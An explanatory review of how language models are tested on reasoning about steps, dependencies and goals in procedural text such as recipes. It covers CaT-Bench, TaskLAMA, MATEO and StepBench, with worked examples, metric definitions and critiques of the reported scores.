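# How well language models reason about steps, plans and goals in procedural text: the tests and their results

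## Procedures, plans and goals, and how a model's grasp of them is tested

A procedure, such as a recipe or the instructions for assembling a shelf, is an ordered list of steps, in ordinary language, that serves a stated goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce procedures every day. About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, according to a 2025 count cited in *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026). Models also follow procedures. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, often works through an explicit plan. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that skipping a single step can make the result wrong without any visible sign of error.

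Models usually write instructions that look right, but this is weak evidence that they have kept track of what each step is for. They learn from enormous amounts of text, including recipes, and can reproduce the usual sequence without using the goal to choose the steps. Researchers have built a range of tests to find out when a model uses the goal and when it repeats a familiar sequence.

### A cake in six steps

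Suppose the goal is a sponge cake with a whipped-cream filling.

1. Heat the oven.
2. Mix butter, sugar, eggs and flour into a batter.
3. Bake the batter in a tin.
4. Let the cake cool.
5. Whip the cream until it is stiff.
6. Cut the cake in half and spread the cream between the halves.

Every step has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can do it properly, and effects, which it makes true. Step 6 needs stiff cream and a cool cake, because warm sponge melts cream. Step 4 supplies the cool cake and step 5 the stiff cream, so both must come before step 6 if the cook is to reach the goal. This relation between two steps is called a dependency. *CAT-Bench* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a set of questions about the order of recipe steps, also counts a later step as dependent if it builds on or alters what an earlier one produced, as when a cook dusts the finished cake with sugar.

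Dependencies also pass along a chain. The oven must be hot before the cake bakes, the cake must bake before it cools, and it must cool before the cream goes in, so heating the oven must come before filling the cake, even though the filling doesn't involve an oven. If one draws an arrow from each step to the step that needs it, one of two steps depends on the other exactly when a path of arrows leads from one to the other. This holds for 10 of the 15 possible pairs in the cake recipe. The steps in the other five pairs can be done in either order. The cook can mix the batter before or after turning on the oven, and can whip the cream any time before step 6.

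A partial order fixes the order of steps that depend on each other and leaves the rest open. For the cake, it allows ten of the 720 possible sequences of six steps. The numbered list gives only one of those ten, without showing which neighbouring steps could be swapped, such as steps 4 and 5.

### Scripts and plans

The distinction between repeating a sequence and working one out is older than language models. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted to build programs that understand stories. Their book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977) treated scripts and plans as separate kinds of knowledge.

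A script is a stereotyped sequence of events for a familiar situation. The standard example is a restaurant visit, in which the customer enters, finds a table, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Someone who reads that John ordered lasagna, paid and went home will assume that he ate it, because the script includes eating. Scripts can branch. In a cafeteria, the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it from a waiter, but still eats and pays.

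In *Using Knowledge to Understand* (1975), Schank used a hungry bear to explain the difference between a script and a plan. A bear that has always lived in the same forest goes to the bees' nest where it has always found honey. It has a script, a course of action that "need only be blindly followed in order to achieve a goal". A bear that is new to the woods knows only what it likes to eat, so it has to create a plan to find food, get to it and take it. Each part of the plan has preconditions. If another animal holds the food, the bear must first solve that problem, perhaps by bargaining or stealing. For Schank, a bear that takes a ready-made plan from memory has "cheated" and used a script, however well the plan works.

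Plans mattered in practice because scripts could not cover every situation. Schank and Abelson's program SAM, described in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), used scripts to understand stories. It could have handled any story if all stories were made of scripts and somebody had supplied them. Schank and Abelson wrote in *Plans*, a chapter of the 1977 book, that nobody can supply every script, but that people can handle new situations because they have "access to the mechanisms that underlie scripts".

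People do rely heavily on scripts, though. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) asked 33 students to list what happens when people eat at a restaurant. Of the 730 actions the students listed in total, only four came from just one person. In another experiment, people read texts with some script actions out of order and tended to recall them in the usual order. Memory can thus put steps back into their normal order with little help from reasoning. Relying on a script is not a defect in itself, since it saves effort and usually works.

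The boundary is also less clear than the bear example suggests. Schank described a script as a causal chain in which each action creates the conditions for the next, so a script for baking may well include the knowledge that the cake cools before the cream goes in. If a model correctly answers that step 4 must precede step 6, it may have stored that fact or inferred that a warm sponge would melt the cream, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

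The word "script" is now used more loosely. *ScEdit* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in a language model, distinguishes narrative scripts, which relate events like a story, from goal-oriented scripts, which list the steps towards a goal. A goal-oriented script in this sense is any procedure, even one that nobody knows by heart.

### Making the difference visible

For a familiar task in its usual form, the script and the plan contain the same steps, so a model that prints the usual cake recipe doesn't show whether it recalled the script or worked out a plan. The two differ when a tester changes something about the task.

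A tester can swap steps. If the cream is whipped first, a model that relies on the usual sequence should reject the new order, while a model that relies on the goal should accept it and reject only an order that puts the filling before the cooling. A tester can also change the goal. A plain cake doesn't need steps 5 and 6, so a model that still includes whipping the cream is following the script. A third option is to remove a requirement. If the oven is still hot from the previous cake, step 1 is unnecessary, although nearly every recipe includes it.

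The last of these changes leads to a measurement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, study everyday choices with a hidden constraint, a requirement of the goal that the question does not state, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They argue that a correct answer to such a question is ambiguous, because a model may give it out of habit. So they ask each question in two versions, one where the constraint applies and one where a small edit removes it and reverses the right answer. Their measure, selectivity, is

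S = p(constraint present) − p(constraint absent),

where p is the probability that the model chooses the action that the constraint calls for. Applied to the cake, the tester would ask whether to heat the oven first, once with a cold oven and once with a hot one. A model that always says yes gets every cold-oven question right and has a selectivity of 0. A model whose answer follows the state of the oven has a selectivity of 1.

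Li and colleagues claim only that a selective model's answers track the constraint, and they make no claim about how the model computes them. A model could have stored the exception along with the rule, since many cooks have written online that the cream can be kept in the fridge. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger when the altered situation is less common.

### Why ordinary instructions are hard to score

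These tests all assume that the tester knows the right answer. Chang and colleagues distinguish descriptive procedures, which a model can only put into words, from executable ones, which researchers can check by running the steps. Instructions for replacing a kitchen tap are descriptive, and it would be impractical to replace a tap to grade each answer.

Instead, testers usually compare the model's version with a reference procedure, often from a website. Comparing the words can make a bad procedure score well and a good one score badly. A copy of the cake recipe that lacks step 4 shares almost every word with the reference, but the cream melts. A recipe that whips the cream first and is phrased differently may share few words with the reference and still produce a good cake. Comparing the order is risky too, since a tester who accepts only the printed order rejects nine of the ten sequences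 that work. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores one of its tests this way but acknowledges that a different order "is not necessarily an invalid plan".

Formal planning avoids the problem by describing the world completely, commonly in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task lists the objects, the starting state, the facts that make up the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*). For example, the action "fill" might have the preconditions "cake cool" and "cream stiff" and the effect "cake filled". A plan, in the strict sense, is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds.

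A short program can check such a plan. Beginning with the starting state, it checks that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. All ten valid orders for the cake would pass. Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving problems in that class stays fast as the problems grow.

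The checker's verdict is certain only relative to the written description. If the author forgot to include that warm sponge melts cream, the program will accept a plan for a cake that fails. The verdict does not depend on what the names mean, so testers can also use obfuscation, which replaces every meaningful name with a random string and leaves the logic unchanged. A drop in a model's score then suggests that it relied on the familiar words, though random strings may also be harder for a model to handle.

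Panda and colleagues combine plainly worded steps with scoring as exact as in formal planning. Each step is a small calculation. For example, a procedure might start with two numbers, add them, and then subtract the second from the sum. The scoring is exact because a program can compute the correct value of every step. But the steps have no purpose beyond the final number, so the test measures only whether a model follows instructions, not whether it understands why they are there.

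### The kinds of test

Eight kinds of test cover most of this research.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must do | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a pair of steps | A recipe and two of its steps | Say whether one must come before the other | Against dependencies that people have marked; precision, recall and F1 |
| Restore an order | A goal and its steps, shuffled | Put the steps in sequence | Exact-order accuracy: the share of procedures in precisely the reference order |
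| Write a procedure | A goal, sometimes with materials and a number of steps | Write all the steps | Valid-plan rate: the share in which a judge finds no critical failure |
| Carry out a procedure | The complete steps and the input values | Perform every step and give the result | Against values that a program computes |
| Report the state | A text about a process and a point in it | Say what is where, or what has changed | Against records by human annotators |
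| Find a formal plan | Actions, a starting state and a goal | Give a sequence of actions | A program runs the plan |
| Infer a goal | A formal description, candidate goals and some of an agent's actions | Name the likeliest goal or goals | Correct if the true goal is among those named; testers also count how many the model named |
| Notice an unstated requirement | An everyday choice, with and without the hidden constraint | Choose an action | Selectivity |

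Variants of these tests include those of Rahmani and colleagues, who also remove a step and ask the model to supply it, or replace a step with one from another procedure and ask the model to identify the replacement. In goal recognition, the reverse of planning, the model is given the actions and has to judge which goal best explains them. Gusmão and colleagues expect this to suit language models better than planning does, because the model evaluates a sequence of actions rather than producing one.

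### Scores, judges and familiar text

For the answer "dependent", precision is the share of the pairs a model calls dependent that really are, and recall is the share of the truly dependent pairs that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Suppose a model treats the printed order of the cake recipe as binding and calls all 15 pairs dependent. Its recall is 1, its precision is 10/15, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.80. But it finds none of the five free pairs, so its F1 for the answer "free" is 0. The macro F1 is the unweighted average of these two F1 scores, so the failure on free pairs lowers it to 0.40.

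A second language model, called an LLM judge, often grades the procedures a model writes. Chang and colleagues tell the judge to look for critical failures, errors severe enough to prevent the goal from being reached or make the instructions unusable, and to ignore harmless differences from the reference. On 200 procedures, the verdicts of their best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, matched the majority of three human annotators 83.0% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with their colleagues 84.7% to 88.5% of the time. A judge with this level of agreement can rank models whose performance differs widely, but its approval does not guarantee that a particular set of instructions works.

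How a model reaches its answer can also affect its score. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to write out its intermediate reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models learn to do this at length during training. The order matters because an explanation written after the answer cannot have guided it. Gusmão and colleagues have their models answer first and then explain, and they treat the explanations as after-the-fact justifications.

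A remaining concern is that test items or close copies of them may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Recipes and how-to pages are on the open web, where the training data also come from. To guard against this, Rahmani and colleagues keep a separate set of 214 procedures from articles that first appeared in 2026. Chang and colleagues instead contaminated two models on purpose by training them further on the source documents, up to ten times over. The models learned to predict those documents almost word for word, but scores for writing the procedures in them rose by at most 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger.

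These checks concern memory of particular texts, but a script is more general. A cake recipe written last week is a new text, but its sequence of steps has appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model may do well on it just by relying on the usual order of steps.

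## Must one recipe step come before another? The CaT-Bench questions

CaT-Bench (Lal et al., 2024) tests whether a model keeps track of dependencies in a recipe by asking whether one step must come before another. The model doesn't have to write a procedure or put all the steps in order. A program can mark the answers because people have already recorded which actions depend on which.

### From a recipe to a question

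The records come from the English Recipe Flow Graph Corpus, a collection of 300 recipes that Yamakata, Mori and Carroll published in 2020. A recipe flow graph is a diagram with arrows from each action to the actions that need its result. Lal and colleagues used the graphs to connect whole steps. As in the cake example, they counted two steps as dependent if and only if a path of arrows leads from one to the other.

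Each pair of steps gives two questions. If step i comes before step j in the printed recipe, the questions are "Must step i happen before step j?" and "Must step j happen after step i?" The right answer to both is "yes" if the pair is dependent and "no" if it is independent. Lal and colleagues kept only some of the independent pairs so that the two kinds would be equally common. This gave 2,840 questions about 57 recipes, with 710 "before" questions and 710 "after" questions for each kind of pair. Another 1,420 questions are about recipes with two independent steps swapped.

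Each question asks whether two steps must happen in their printed order, so a reader who assumes that the printed order is always binding will answer "yes" every time.

Lal and colleagues illustrate the questions with a recipe for strawberry shortcakes. From step 6 on, it runs roughly as follows:

6. Halve the dough.
7. Add sugar and beat to stiff peaks.
8. Put the pieces on a baking tray.
9. Bake them.
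10. Cool them on a rack.
11. Mix butter with lemon zest.
12. Beat cream until it starts to thicken.
13. Roll each half into a thick circle.
14. Split the shortcakes and assemble them.

Step 8 must happen before step 10 because the dough has to be on the tray before it can bake in step 9, and the cakes have to bake before they can cool in step 10. Someone who looked only for a direct link between trays and racks could miss this dependency.

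The second question is whether step 12 must happen after step 7. The official answer is "no", because the sugar goes into the dough while the cream makes the filling. That reason is hard to accept, since dough does not form stiff peaks. In step 13, the cook also rolls out dough that came out of the oven three steps earlier, so steps 7 and 13 seem to have been swapped. If they are swapped back, "no" is right because rolling dough and beating cream don't depend on each other. As printed, step 7 finishes the cream that step 12 begins, so step 7 depends on step 12, the reverse of the printed order.

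One faulty illustration does not show that the questions are faulty. But Lal and colleagues report no human score on the yes/no questions, so it is unclear how close a careful cook would come to a perfect score.

### The answers of 2024

Lal and colleagues first asked the models to answer only "yes" or "no", without giving them any worked examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models tested, had the best macro F1, at 0.59. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 0.49, while flipping a coin would score about 0.50.

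GPT-4o's answers were far from random, though. It recognised 92% of the dependent pairs (a recall of 0.92) but only 19% of the independent ones, whose steps a cook could do in either order. Its score is similar to that of a model that always answers "yes". Since half of the pairs are independent, such a model has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on dependent pairs, an F1 of 0 on independent pairs, and a macro F1 of 0.33.

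Most of the other models were also biased towards answering that one step depends on another. Lal and colleagues suggest that the models use the order of the steps as a shortcut, treating a later step as probably dependent on an earlier one. The bias was strongest for steps that are far apart, where models usually recognised only about 20% of the independent pairs. The shortcut is a reasonable rule of thumb, since much of what happens at the end of a recipe does depend on what happened at the start, but it can be applied without considering what the two steps do.

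The wording of the question may have added to the bias. Lal and colleagues gave the human raters who judged the models' explanations examples and a definition of "must", which said that one step must follow another if it requires the other's outcome. The models received only the recipe and the question. Anyone who took "must" to mean "should, if you are following this recipe" would answer "yes" to almost every question. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.68 when the prompt included five solved questions chosen for their similarity to the one at hand. The solved questions may have clarified what was being asked or helped the model identify the dependencies. Taking a majority vote over several of its answers made no difference.

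Asking for an explanation after the answer also improved most models' scores, and raised Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73. Shortly before publication, Lal and colleagues added o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 0.80 without examples. Its F1 was 0.83 on dependent pairs and 0.76 on independent ones, so the bias had shrunk but remained.

### Two tests of consistency

A score does not show how a model arrived at its answers, so Lal and colleagues also checked whether the answers stayed the same when they should.

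The first check, temporal consistency, compares a model's answers to the two wordings. "Must step 8 happen before step 10?" and "Must step 10 happen after step 8?" are the same question, so a model that has worked out the relation between the steps will give the same answer to both.

For the second, order contrastive consistency, they swapped two independent steps in the recipe and repeated the question with the same step numbers. Suppose step 7 is rolling the dough and step 12 is beating the cream. After the swap, step 7 is beating the cream and step 12 is rolling the dough, and the question is still whether step 12 must happen after step 7. The right answer is "no" in both versions. Only the order of the two actions differs, so a changed answer means that the order of the text influenced the model.

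| Model and what it gave | Recall, dependent | Recall, independent | Macro F1 | Same answer to "before" and "after" | Same answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer only | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 52% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, answer only | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 80% | 48% |
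| GPT-4o, answer, then explanation | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 67% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer only | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer, then explanation | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 80% | 60% |

On the first check, random guessing would give consistent answers half the time, and several models did little better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, was consistent on only 46% of pairs, or 43% when it also explained its answers. Guessing does not easily explain a rate below one half, which suggests that the model tended to answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other.

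Most of GPT-4o's much higher consistency score, 80%, follows from its bias toward answering "yes", which it did on about 87% of all questions. Random answers with the same share of "yes" would agree about 77% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A model that always answers "yes" would pass both consistency checks perfectly. The checks can therefore reveal a model's failures, but a high score is evidence of good reasoning only if the model also has good recall on independent pairs.

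Swapping the steps separates two ways of answering that look alike in the ordinary questions. A model that always treats the printed order as binding should answer "yes" both before and after the swap. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, fits this description fairly well. It gave the same answer after the swap to 84% of the questions. Since it had answered "no" to only 23% of the original questions, it must have answered "yes" both times to at least 61%.

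A model that has learned the usual order of cooking steps and treats it as binding should instead answer "yes" when the steps are in that order and "no" when they are reversed. GPT-4o changed 52% of its answers when the steps were reversed. It had answered "no" to only 19% of the original questions, so at least 33% of all its answers changed from a wrong "yes" to a right "no". It was right more often on the rearranged recipes than on the normal ones. We would expect these results from a model that relies on the usual order, though the scores alone can't prove that GPT-4o does.

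Another possible reason for the change is that swapping two independent steps can spoil a recipe when other steps lie between them. In the sponge cake from the previous section, baking (step 3) and whipping the cream (step 5) are independent, but after a swap the cook cools the cake in step 4 and bakes it in step 5. The shortcake list has the same defect, with its dough rolled out after baking. A model that detected such an error might well change its answer, and the test would count that as a failure.

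### Explaining before and after the answer

Lal and colleagues compared three ways of questioning GPT-4o. It scored 0.49 when it gave only an answer, 0.60 with chain-of-thought prompting, and 0.70 when it answered first and explained afterwards.

This result is odd because an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have guided it. The only difference was the request, which told the model to explain "why or why not" and prescribed a format for the reply. Being told to give reasons may make a model interpret "must" more strictly, but the experiment did not test this. The improvement shows how much the score depends on the wording of the request.

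Reasoning before answering made the bias toward calling steps dependent worse in one respect. GPT-4o's recall on dependent pairs rose to 0.98, but its recall on independent pairs was only about 0.32, calculated from the published averages. The reasoning often explained nothing, for instance only stating that two steps were independent, and was sometimes wrong about the state of the ingredients. In one case, GPT-4 justified its answer about a tomato and lentil soup by saying that an eggplant had to cook before blending. These results are not evidence against reasoning in general, because o1-preview also reasons before answering and did better than all the other models.

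Lal and colleagues then had people judge the explanations that four models gave after their answers. Three raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5, for 480 questions, half of them about independent pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged between 3.8 and 3.9, and Llama 3 8B averaged 3.3. Lal and colleagues also recalculated the averages, counting the rating as zero wherever the yes/no answer was wrong, and the best average fell to 2.9.

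The abstract misleadingly concludes from this that, on average, "humans do not agree with model reasoning". The raters' own scores lean towards agreement, and the lower average mixes their opinion of the explanations with the models' error rate. More worryingly, raters often approved of explanations for wrong answers. On independent pairs, Gemini's explanations averaged 3.69, but setting the scores for wrong answers to zero reduced this to 1.58. More than half of the points had therefore gone to explanations of wrong answers, although the raters' instructions for those questions stated that the steps could be done in either order.

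A rating of 5 doesn't guarantee that the reason is sound, either. Raters gave a 5 to a GPT-4 answer that the cook must crush the biscuits for a cheesecake before putting a dish of boiling water in the oven, because the water goes in just before baking, when the base is ready. This describes the usual order well, but the cook could put the water in the oven without having crushed the biscuits.

If an explanation given after the answer correctly traces the path from tray to oven to rack, it therefore shows that the model can put that path into words. It cannot show that the model used the path to decide, since the same model can produce an equally persuasive explanation for the opposite answer. To test whether it did, the tester has to change the recipe and see whether the answer changes too. The questions about hidden constraints in a later section are based on this idea.

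Lal and colleagues also read 50 explanations that GPT-4o gave for wrong answers. Of these, 40% missed a dependency that runs through an intermediate step. For example, GPT-4o answered that cooling the shortcakes did not depend on mixing the flour, although the flour is in the cakes. Another 20% missed an effect of the earlier step, and 18% missed a precondition of the later one. Some of the rest addressed a step that was not part of the question.

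These figures don't fit the model's scores very well. With explanations, GPT-4o missed 14% of the dependent pairs and wrongly called 43% of the independent pairs dependent. About three quarters of its mistakes were therefore false dependencies, whereas at least 78% of the mistakes in the sample are described as missed dependencies. The sample helps show how the model fails to follow a chain, but it explains little about why the model more often reports dependencies that don't exist.

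### An earlier result: TaskLAMA

*TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) had already found this weakness beyond recipes. Its dataset contains 1,612 everyday tasks, such as planning a wedding or installing a light switch. Annotators wrote the steps for each task in their own words, so a model is less likely to have seen the same text before. A second group marked which steps depended on others.

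Yuan and colleagues gave a language model a few solved examples and asked whether one step in a pair should come before the other. It was right 47.5% of the time, or 49.6% when the examples included reasoning, while always answering "no dependency" would have been right 53.8% of the time. The same model was good at writing out the steps of a task. When Yuan and colleagues tried to turn its lists into graphs, treating each list as a fixed sequence worked better than asking the model about pairs of steps with solved examples. They compared each step's immediate prerequisites with those in the human graphs, and the overlap in wording was 18.3 for the fixed sequence and 13.6 for the model's judgements.

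A model can thus put steps in a sensible order without being able to tell which parts of the order matter. Someone who knew the script but had never needed to depart from it would perform the same way. But Yuan and colleagues raised the model's accuracy on pairs to 78.6% with soft-prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and uses training examples to find a numerical prefix for its input. Such a small intervention probably did not teach the model how weddings and light switches work. More likely, the model learned what the annotators counted as a dependency and how to apply its existing knowledge to this kind of question.

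### How far the picture still holds

There appear to be no published CaT-Bench scores for any large model newer than o1-preview. The only later results come from *On the Transferability of Causal Knowledge for Language Models* (Dey and Lal, 2025), which trained versions of Google's T5 and Flan-T5 on the benchmark's questions. These models are far smaller than GPT-3, but they reached macro F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.95. The weakest rose from 0.80 to 0.87 when its training also included pairs of events from news articles, labeled by whether one was a precondition of the other. Most of the mistakes that this kind of training corrected were about independent pairs.

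A small trained model can therefore match or beat o1-preview's 0.80. A high score on CaT-Bench is thus weaker evidence of planning, since a model may reach it by learning the regularities of one set of recipes and labels. The result also shows that very noisy labels did not cause the low scores of 2024, because no model could learn to predict such labels at 0.95.

Newer large models have been tested on two related benchmarks, both with pictures. In *ISO-Bench*, Sadana, Lal and Zhou (2025) took still frames from instructional videos and asked whether the step in the picture had to come before or after a few written steps. People scored 0.98 on a sample of 200 questions. The best model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.62. It had no bias towards answering that steps were dependent, since its recall was 0.61 on both dependent and independent questions. The smaller o4-mini still had this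 bias, with a recall of 0.73 on dependent questions and 0.46 on independent ones. Misread pictures account for part of the gap between models and people. Of 100 wrong answers from GPT-4o and o3, Sadana and colleagues attributed 38 to misreading the picture and 62 to misunderstanding the dependency.

*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) is the closest successor to CaT-Bench. It uses 300 of the dependency graphs that 54 people drew for recipes from an Italian cookery website, where each step has a photograph. A model sees two steps and has to decide whether the first must come before the second, must come after it, or can be done in parallel. It gets credit only if it answers correctly when the steps are shown in each order, so a model that always says the step shown first must come first scores zero.

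OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Roccabruna and colleagues could afford to test on only a fifth of the questions, scored 0.29 when it received just the two steps and the questions. A set of general rules explaining the three relations, without any mention of cooking, doubled this to 0.58. Reasoning about preconditions and effects brought it to 0.73, and a final review of its own answer to 0.74. The bias against independent pairs, which was strong at first, disappeared along the way:

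| GPT-5.1, text and pictures | F1, "before" | F1, "independent" | F1, "after" (steps reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| With rules | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| With reasoning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The rules contained no information about the recipes, so the jump from 0.39 to 0.79 supports the suspicion that low scores came partly from misreading the question. If the same is true of the 2024 models, the original CaT-Bench scores understate their knowledge of recipes. But misreading can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-5.1 had only the text, the rules raised its score from 0.07 to just 0.27, and it needed to reason to reach 0.62. Some of the gain from reasoning may be due to the format, since in that condition the model named one relation instead of answering three separate questions.

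GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, so these scores probably underestimate what current models can do. In the most recent results available, a model no longer treats every pair of steps as dependent when it interprets the question correctly. It still has trouble when the text order differs from the cooking order. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 on dependent steps in their normal order and 0.69 on the same steps in reverse, although the dependency had not changed.

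## Putting shuffled instructions back in order: StepBench

Each CaT-Bench question covers two steps. StepBench, by Rahmani and colleagues, includes a more demanding test in which the model must put all the shuffled steps of a procedure back in order. The benchmark uses 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and has three other tasks with fixed answers on the same material. The best model restored the reference order in 63.0% of cases. Some of its other orderings may also have worked, so its actual success rate may be higher.

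### Earlier tests on wikiHow and recipes

Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, created three kinds of multiple-choice question from more than 110,000 wikiHow articles. In step inference, the model is given a goal and picks which of four steps serves it. For "Prevent Coronavirus", the right answer is washing your hands, and one wrong answer is clapping them. In goal inference, the model is given a step and picks which of four goals it serves. In step ordering, the model is given a goal and two neighbouring steps, such as washing and drying the silver, and picks which comes first.

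Wrong answers drawn at random made the questions too easy, because a step like "buy a used car" clearly has nothing to do with playing the guitar. The researchers therefore used the language model BERT to turn the verbs of each step into a list of numbers, and took the three steps from other wikiHow categories whose numbers were closest to those of the right answer. They then picked one of the four steps at random, made it the right answer and replaced the goal with the one that step came from, so that a model that ignores the goal can do no better than chance.

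The best model, RoBERTa, was trained further on these questions and scored 88.2% on steps, 82.0% on goals and 83.5% on ordering. Two of the researchers averaged between 96.5% and 98.0% on samples. RoBERTa is tiny by present standards, and the more useful result today is about the articles. Many of them, such as "Stay Healthy", list tips in no particular order, so a classifier first selected the roughly 40% that seemed to have one. Three crowd workers then ordered each pair of neighbouring steps or marked it as neutral. All three confirmed the article's order for 35.6% of the pairs, and only these went into the test. At most one worker confirmed it for another 33%. Careless workers may explain some of this, but many neighbouring steps can probably be swapped even in articles that do have an order.

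Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, moved from pairs to whole recipes of six to eight steps. To avoid recipes with interchangeable steps, they asked a Llama 3 model twice whether each step depended on the one before, and kept the 1,740 recipes out of 5,000 that passed both times. The filter was unreliable. In the paper's example, an apple and cheese casserole, the cook can put the apples in the dish before, during or after mixing the topping. The filter's explanation for judging a quinoa recipe strictly ordered refers to a blender that the recipe doesn't use.

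Anika and Miah also told the models to rely on their "understanding of typical recipe structure". This amounts to asking for the script.

StepBench gives partial credit in four ways. Step accuracy is the share of steps in their printed position. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of steps in the same order as in the printed text, minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for the printed order to −1 for its exact reverse. The third measure is the length of the longest series of steps that the two orders share, allowing for gaps, and the fourth is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one order into the other. Both are divided by the number of steps.

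None of these measures whether the recipe works, as two ways of ordering the sponge cake from the first section show:

| Order of steps | Result | Steps in printed position | Kendall's tau | Longest shared series | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 (whip the cream first) | A good cake | 1 of 6 | 0.47 | 5 of 6 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4 (fill the cake before cooling it) | Melted cream | 3 of 6 | 0.73 | 5 of 6 | 0.33 |

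The spoiled cake does better on two measures and ties on the others.

Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, did best of the five small models that Anika and Miah tested. Without solved examples, it put 71% of steps in their printed position and had a tau of 0.92. Llama 3.1 8B, with three solved examples, got only 45% of positions right but still had a tau of 0.83, because a single misplaced step can shift all the steps after it. Scores fell as recipes grew longer and as the shuffle moved steps further from their original places. The second pattern suggests that the input order influenced the models' answers, but longer recipes were also shuffled more thoroughly.

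### How StepBench is built

Rahmani and colleagues started with 3,637 wikiHow articles. An article often describes several methods, and they treated each as a separate procedure, which gave 10,305 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to discard candidates that were collections of advice. The model then removed steps it judged unnecessary from the rest, and reordered the remaining steps where it judged the order wrong. The final procedures cover 81 categories and have a median of four steps.

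Four tasks have fixed answers that a program can mark:

- Choose the last step from four options, given the goal and all the earlier steps.
- Recover a missing step from four options, given the steps on either side of the gap.
- Find a wrong step that has replaced one of the original steps.
- Restore the order of the shuffled steps.

StepBench also has models write the next step or a full plan, which an LLM judge then grades.

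The wrong options, or distractors, come from other procedures. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists, finds the closest matches. The first distractor is the step most similar to the missing step. The other two are the steps that best match the procedure as a whole, one from the same category and one from a different category. For the wrong-step task, the replacement comes from the same category, so a model cannot find it just by noticing a change of topic.

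Distractors of the first kind may sometimes be reasonable answers themselves. Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch tried matching whole steps in 2020 but gave it up because it produced distractors that meant the same as the right answer, such as "play basic scales" for "practice basic scales". Even with their better method, all three crowd workers chose the expected answer for only 54.3% of the step questions, and the researchers dropped the rest from the main test. The human checks on StepBench covered the procedures but not the distractors, so some models may have lost points for reasonable answers.

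### An uneven profile

Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them in two settings each, for a total of 14 configurations. The table shows eight of these. Rahmani and colleagues report edit distance as a similarity, so higher is better.

| Model | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Exact order | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
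| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 73.4 |
| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.0 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.7 | 30.5 | 57.3 | 48.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 65.4 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 45.9 |

Ordering is the most difficult task according to the abstract, and the best models did get their lowest raw scores on it. But ordering is also harder to get right by guessing. A random guess is right 25% of the time when choosing among four options, but only about 4% of the time when ordering four steps. Relative to chance, Qwen3 32B did far better at ordering than at recovering a missing step.

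Some of the scores on missing steps are suspiciously low. Qwen3 14B chose the right last step 53.9% of the time but the right missing step only 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing, although it was given the steps after the gap. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the low scores, because "step index" could mean the number of the option or the position of the gap.

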